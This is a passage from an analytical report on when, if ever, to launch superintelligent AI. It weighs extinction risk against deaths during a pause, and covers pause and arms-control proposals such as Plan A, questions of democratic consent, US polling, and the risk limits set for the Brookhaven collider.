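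When rivals are more alike, the follower catches up sooner. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months to catch up. An agreement could then begin only if monitoring were cheaper than in the main example. Gan has no evidence for how much countries value winning and restraint, so the dates are useful mainly for comparing different terms.

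In the launch formula, verification lowers λ. If λ fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the ceiling for an actor who counts only its own victory would fall from 77 to 50 percent.

The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that would let the United States and China take their time without fear of the other racing ahead. In the project's *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan, the plan includes a five-year pause from 2035, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. The pause is more than three times as long as his main example can support.

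Plan A would deal with the growth in computing power by destroying any added since the deal if the deal breaks down, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the two could build them in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. If this worked, a country caught cheating would lose much of the advantage it had gained by waiting to cheat.

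### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up some of its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. If risk falls at the rate he assumes for the "safety windfall", a six-month pause would cut a 50 percent risk to 33 percent. Even a short lead is therefore valuable, but Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months long.

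A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom thinks it could also go wrong in more ways. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. A national security exemption could shift work into military programmes, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power. Officials might also add paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the main danger. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Allowing launches that meet a safety standard might be better in theory, but writing the standard precisely enough would be hard.

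An international ban with good verification could close the military loophole. But it would leave nowhere for development to continue, which would make permanent abandonment more likely. The system that enforced the ban might also become a step towards global totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, work would continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate. Bostrom is more favourable to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

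Supporters of a pause have replies to several of these objections. Kokotajlo says in his interview that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. Plan A has no single global regulator; each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. In Gan's model, adding labs makes a race more dangerous, so this part of the plan depends on a speed limit that binds every lab.

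*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI applications. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues believe that tracking AI chips and checking their use would be enough to prevent superintelligence if the agreement began today. They concede that the political will doesn't yet exist and that technical advances could weaken the controls.

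Bostrom also worries that if a pause comes too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. The researcher Tom Davidson would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, but he supports efforts to bring a pause closer because the world is so far from being able to agree on one.

Bostrom also worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. Gan's model can't be used to test this, because in it the danger of moving to a stronger system depends on how much stronger the system is and how much safety research came first, not on how quickly the move happens. Plan A proposes destroying the new computing power if the deal fails, which would address the advances in chips but not those in algorithms.

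The basic model can be used to estimate how likely a pause must be to become permanent before launching now is the better choice (this calculation, too, is derived here). Suppose a pause either ends on the best date or never ends, and people now alive get none of the unlimited reward if it never ends. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching now is worth 50 percent of the reward and the best pause is worth 54 percent. Pausing is therefore better only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 7 percent. If the risk instead starts at 80 percent, pausing is better even if that chance is 50 percent.

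## Who may accept such a risk on everyone's behalf?

A launch could raise expected welfare without anyone having the right to carry it out. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still has to ask the patient. Growiec and Prettner calculate what "a benevolent social planner" would accept on behalf of humankind, but no such planner exists.

Bostrom separates the question of when to launch from the question of who should decide. His paper concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." A commenter on the forum version complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes and left the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs could inform it. Likewise, one can work out the consequences of each launch date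 without saying who should choose. Bostrom added that the real decision would probably come from processes that are not fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people might nudge it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 critique, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation. Bostrom conceded on the forum that people might well quote his paper in that careless way. His disclaimer is clear, but the paper also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot, and many readers will take that as advice.

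### Would a majority be enough?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi reaching a bridge that has just started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

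Five minutes is a trivial reward, so the example is little help in judging how much risk an enormous reward could justify. But the driver's duty to ask the passengers does not seem to depend on the reward. If jumping the gap would make them rich, the driver would still have to ask.

It is harder to say what asking eight billion people would involve. In medicine, each patient can refuse. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that if everyone affected by a large engineering project could veto it, hardly any would go ahead. Hansson also thinks anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because some people could not opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical rule doesn't fit such decisions, but that AI companies still need democratic consent. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his 2026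 critique, he asks for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population" and objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

A majority vote would still impose risks on the people who lost it. In an example derived for this report, three voters have constant yearly death rates of 10 percent, 2.5 percent and 0.07 percent, and none of them is impatient. The reward is unlimited, and the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The sick voter wants to launch after 3 months, the middle one after 9 years and the healthy one after 41 years. In this model, each voter likes a date less the further it is from their own best date in either direction, so the middle voter's date beats any other in a majority vote.

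That outcome leaves the sick voter with a 33 percent chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50 percent on the date that would be best for them. The healthy voter's chance is 80 percent instead of 97. Each has a complaint against the majority, and no single launch date could satisfy both. Majority consent makes the decision more legitimate, but it doesn't give each person the control a patient has over an operation.

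### What people want besides more years

The basic model counts years of life and their quality. Häggström doubts that most people think this way. He expects that the average person would swear in disbelief if asked to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, let alone 95 percent, for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of the model could say that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström regards that as paternalism, and he won't accept paternalism that comes with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone.

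A commenter on the forum listed several things that the model leaves out. People want their children to have happy lives, they want the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered each point:

- Concern for parents roughly offsets concern for children, as he had argued in the paper.
- The wish that humanity should survive belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he had set aside.
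- AI could make the world easier to understand by explaining it better or by improving people's minds. Most people already can't explain how their devices work.

The answer about humanity's survival leaves the biggest gap. People who already exist want humanity to continue, so a complete account of their interests would have to include that preference. Another commenter illustrated this by imagining that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives a happy life. He thought nearly any politician would call that a terrible catastrophe, although nobody now alive would die any sooner. Bostrom replied that governments do far more for current citizens than for future generations, and often leave future generations with large debts. He thought "benefit currently existing citizens" was a less bad description of what governments do than neutrality between everyone who might ever live. That may be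 right, but people who care much less about future generations than about themselves can still care whether humanity goes extinct.

Even a modest concern for future generations makes a large difference. One commenter modified Bostrom's model by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. The figures below, derived for this report, apply the same idea to an unlimited reward. They assume an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, no impatience, and a 50 percent risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year. The best launch date for people now alive is in 9 years, when the risk is 19 percent and their chance of living until the launch and surviving it is 64 percent. If they are willing to give up a tenth of that chance, leaving 58 percent, they can wait 19 years, by which time the risk is 7 percent.

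### What do the polls say?

Polls suggest that most Americans want to live longer but oppose building superintelligence. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes paying an online polling service to survey Americans from early 2025 on. When asked whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the option of changing their minds, 66 percent said yes and 14 percent said no. About a third thought technology to extend healthy life should be a top priority. But only 6 percent thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, while 75 percent thought it was a bad one.

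These answers don't measure how much risk people would accept, because the question about AI included neither a promise of longer life nor a probability of disaster. The blogger also warns that wording can change the results greatly, and the polling company's terms prevented him from naming it.

In September 2026 the firm Public First polled Americans online for the news site Politico. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) gives the results:

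| Question | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pause work on more advanced AI, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause | 31% continue |
| Let the US fall behind to make AI safer, or take the risk to stay ahead? | 43% fall behind | 37% take the risk |
| Is there any risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 78% yes | 7% no |

The 78 percent includes 17 points from people who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. The cautious answers were the most popular, but no policy option had a majority. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a poll in the same month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That preference fits a model with a choice of launch date better than one that only allows launching now or never.

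Häggström's condition, a well-informed electorate that treats AI as a central issue, looks far from being met. In a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered US voters, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 percent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Concern may have risen since. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86 percent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. Both polls cover the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population.

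The web page *Should we build ASI* describes a global vote on a superintelligence with a 90 percent chance of bringing utopia, including lives as long as people want, and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The result would be hard to interpret, because someone could vote no either to reject the technology for good or to wait for better odds. A person who follows the model should vote no and ask for another vote in about four years if the reward is unlimited, nobody is impatient, people die at today's rate and the risk falls by a tenth each year. A useful survey would offer the option of a later vote and vary both the risk and the length of the delay.

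### Is a gamble with everyone's life better than a massacre?

A commenter built an objection on Bostrom's footnote about reading the catastrophe probability as the fraction of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have without a launch. The launch is therefore acceptable under the now-or-never model, just as it is when there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies.

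Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the killing could have descendants. A person who rejects the killing should therefore reject the gamble too. The commenter added that the deal would still be horrible even if one chose the survivors by lot or kept families together.

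The objection also applies to launches at much lower risks. In the model, launching at the 34 percent ceiling counts the same as the certain death of about 2.8 billion people.

Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences were equally good or bad. He also noted that a lottery gives everyone the same chance but leads to extremely unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would object to.

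The distinction between killing and allowing progress is a better defence for a government that declines to stop a launch than for the company that launches, because the company would itself be doing something that might kill everyone. The point about equality is stronger. Everybody shares the same fate in the gamble, so nobody gets a thousand years of life through a neighbour's death. That is a reason to prefer the gamble, but it has to outweigh the possible end of humanity.

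Jones, whose model also scores the two cases alike, acknowledged that many people would treat them differently. It is less clear which they would think worse. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judge human extinction. When asked in the most straightforward way, participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. Many people may therefore not share the commenter's view that the gamble is worse than the massacre, though they could still reject both.

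Someone who gives extinction extra weight can include that weight in the model. If the death of everyone is twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the ceiling halves from 34 to 17 percent, as it did when failure was assumed to be as bad as success is good.

### How physicists set a limit for everyone else

Physicists faced a similar question around 2000, when the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was preparing to start a new particle collider. Some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would absorb ordinary matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had convincing theoretical arguments against this. Two groups also used the fact that natural particle collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or large numbers of stars to calculate upper limits on the risk.

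The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how the groups had described those limits. One group had called a limit of one in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life "safe and stringent". With six billion people alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000. The first version of that group's paper said a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a description the group withdrew after Kent's criticism. These figures are upper limits, and the real risk could have been far smaller or zero.

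Kent compared the limits with public policy on radiation. Even with very risk-tolerant assumptions that gave no value to future lives, he found that consistency with that policy would require a catastrophe risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one expected death every 170,000 years.

Kent's limit on the risk from a collider doesn't carry over to a technology that might end most disease. A collider offers mainly knowledge, and postponing it leads to few deaths, so there is much less to weigh against the danger. In a now-or-never choice, a technology that makes life better by one part in a billion justifies a risk of about one in a billion. If a launch had to meet Kent's limit, and the risk started at 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, society would have to wait 321 years, and everyone now alive would be dead by then.

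Kent's complaint about who set the limit applies much better here. The people in charge of the experiment chose the scientists who decided what was safe, and those scientists used their own standards rather than a limit agreed beforehand. As he understood it, the US government approved the collider partly on the basis of the flawed first version. He recommended agreeing on acceptable risks in advance, doing the safety research well before the experiment and involving experts with no stake in it. An AI company that counts only its own victory has such a stake, which in the racing model can more than double the risk it is willing to take.

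Other industries have numerical limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US aviation guidance allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a system can do instead of stating a probability of harm. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that public deliberation, not engineers or companies, should set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. Aviation regulators can check their limits against accident records, but nobody could check a limit on extinction risk that way.

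A public limit would also need to cover the total risk from all launches. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. At 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The same mistake appeared in the collider debate, where one group claimed the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the group's limit on the risk still allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time.

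### Nobody agreed to wait, either

Refusing to launch also harms people who never agreed to wait. If a successful launch would end most disease and ageing, many of the 62 million people who die in each year of a pause would otherwise have had a chance of a much longer life. A rule that gave everyone a veto over the launch would, if applied evenly, also give a dying patient a veto over the pause, and society can't honour both vetoes.

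The deaths that occur during a delay are a serious objection to the view that waiting needs no justification. They don't make an early launch right, because the ceiling already counts them. With a launch risk of 50 percent, a year of research that removes a tenth of the risk saves 415 million lives in expectation. The delay loses about 31 million, since a launch today would have had only a 50 percent chance of saving the people who die in the meantime. At a risk of about 7 percent, the gain and the loss from a year's delay are equal, at roughly 58 million lives each.

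These sums treat a death from disease during a pause as just as bad as a death caused by the launch. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Suppose that a death from delay counts for only a fraction w of a death caused by the launch. If the reward is unlimited, the ceiling becomes

p* = wB/(wB + r),

which is also derived here. If w is one tenth, the ceiling for people now alive at today's death rate falls from 7 percent to 0.7 percent. If deaths from delay don't count at all, the ceiling is zero. Someone who forbids a launch that others want is doing more than failing to help, however, so it would be hard to defend a w of zero for a government that enforces a ban.

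A society that waits can try to compensate the people who lose by waiting, but a failed launch would leave nobody to compensate. The society could spend more on treatments for ageing, or offer cryonics, which preserves people's bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed on the forum that progress in either would make it best for people now alive to wait longer. He thought cryonics faced formidable social obstacles, and in nablatheta's poll only 27 percent of Americans favoured being preserved, even if they could be revived a few decades later to live forever.
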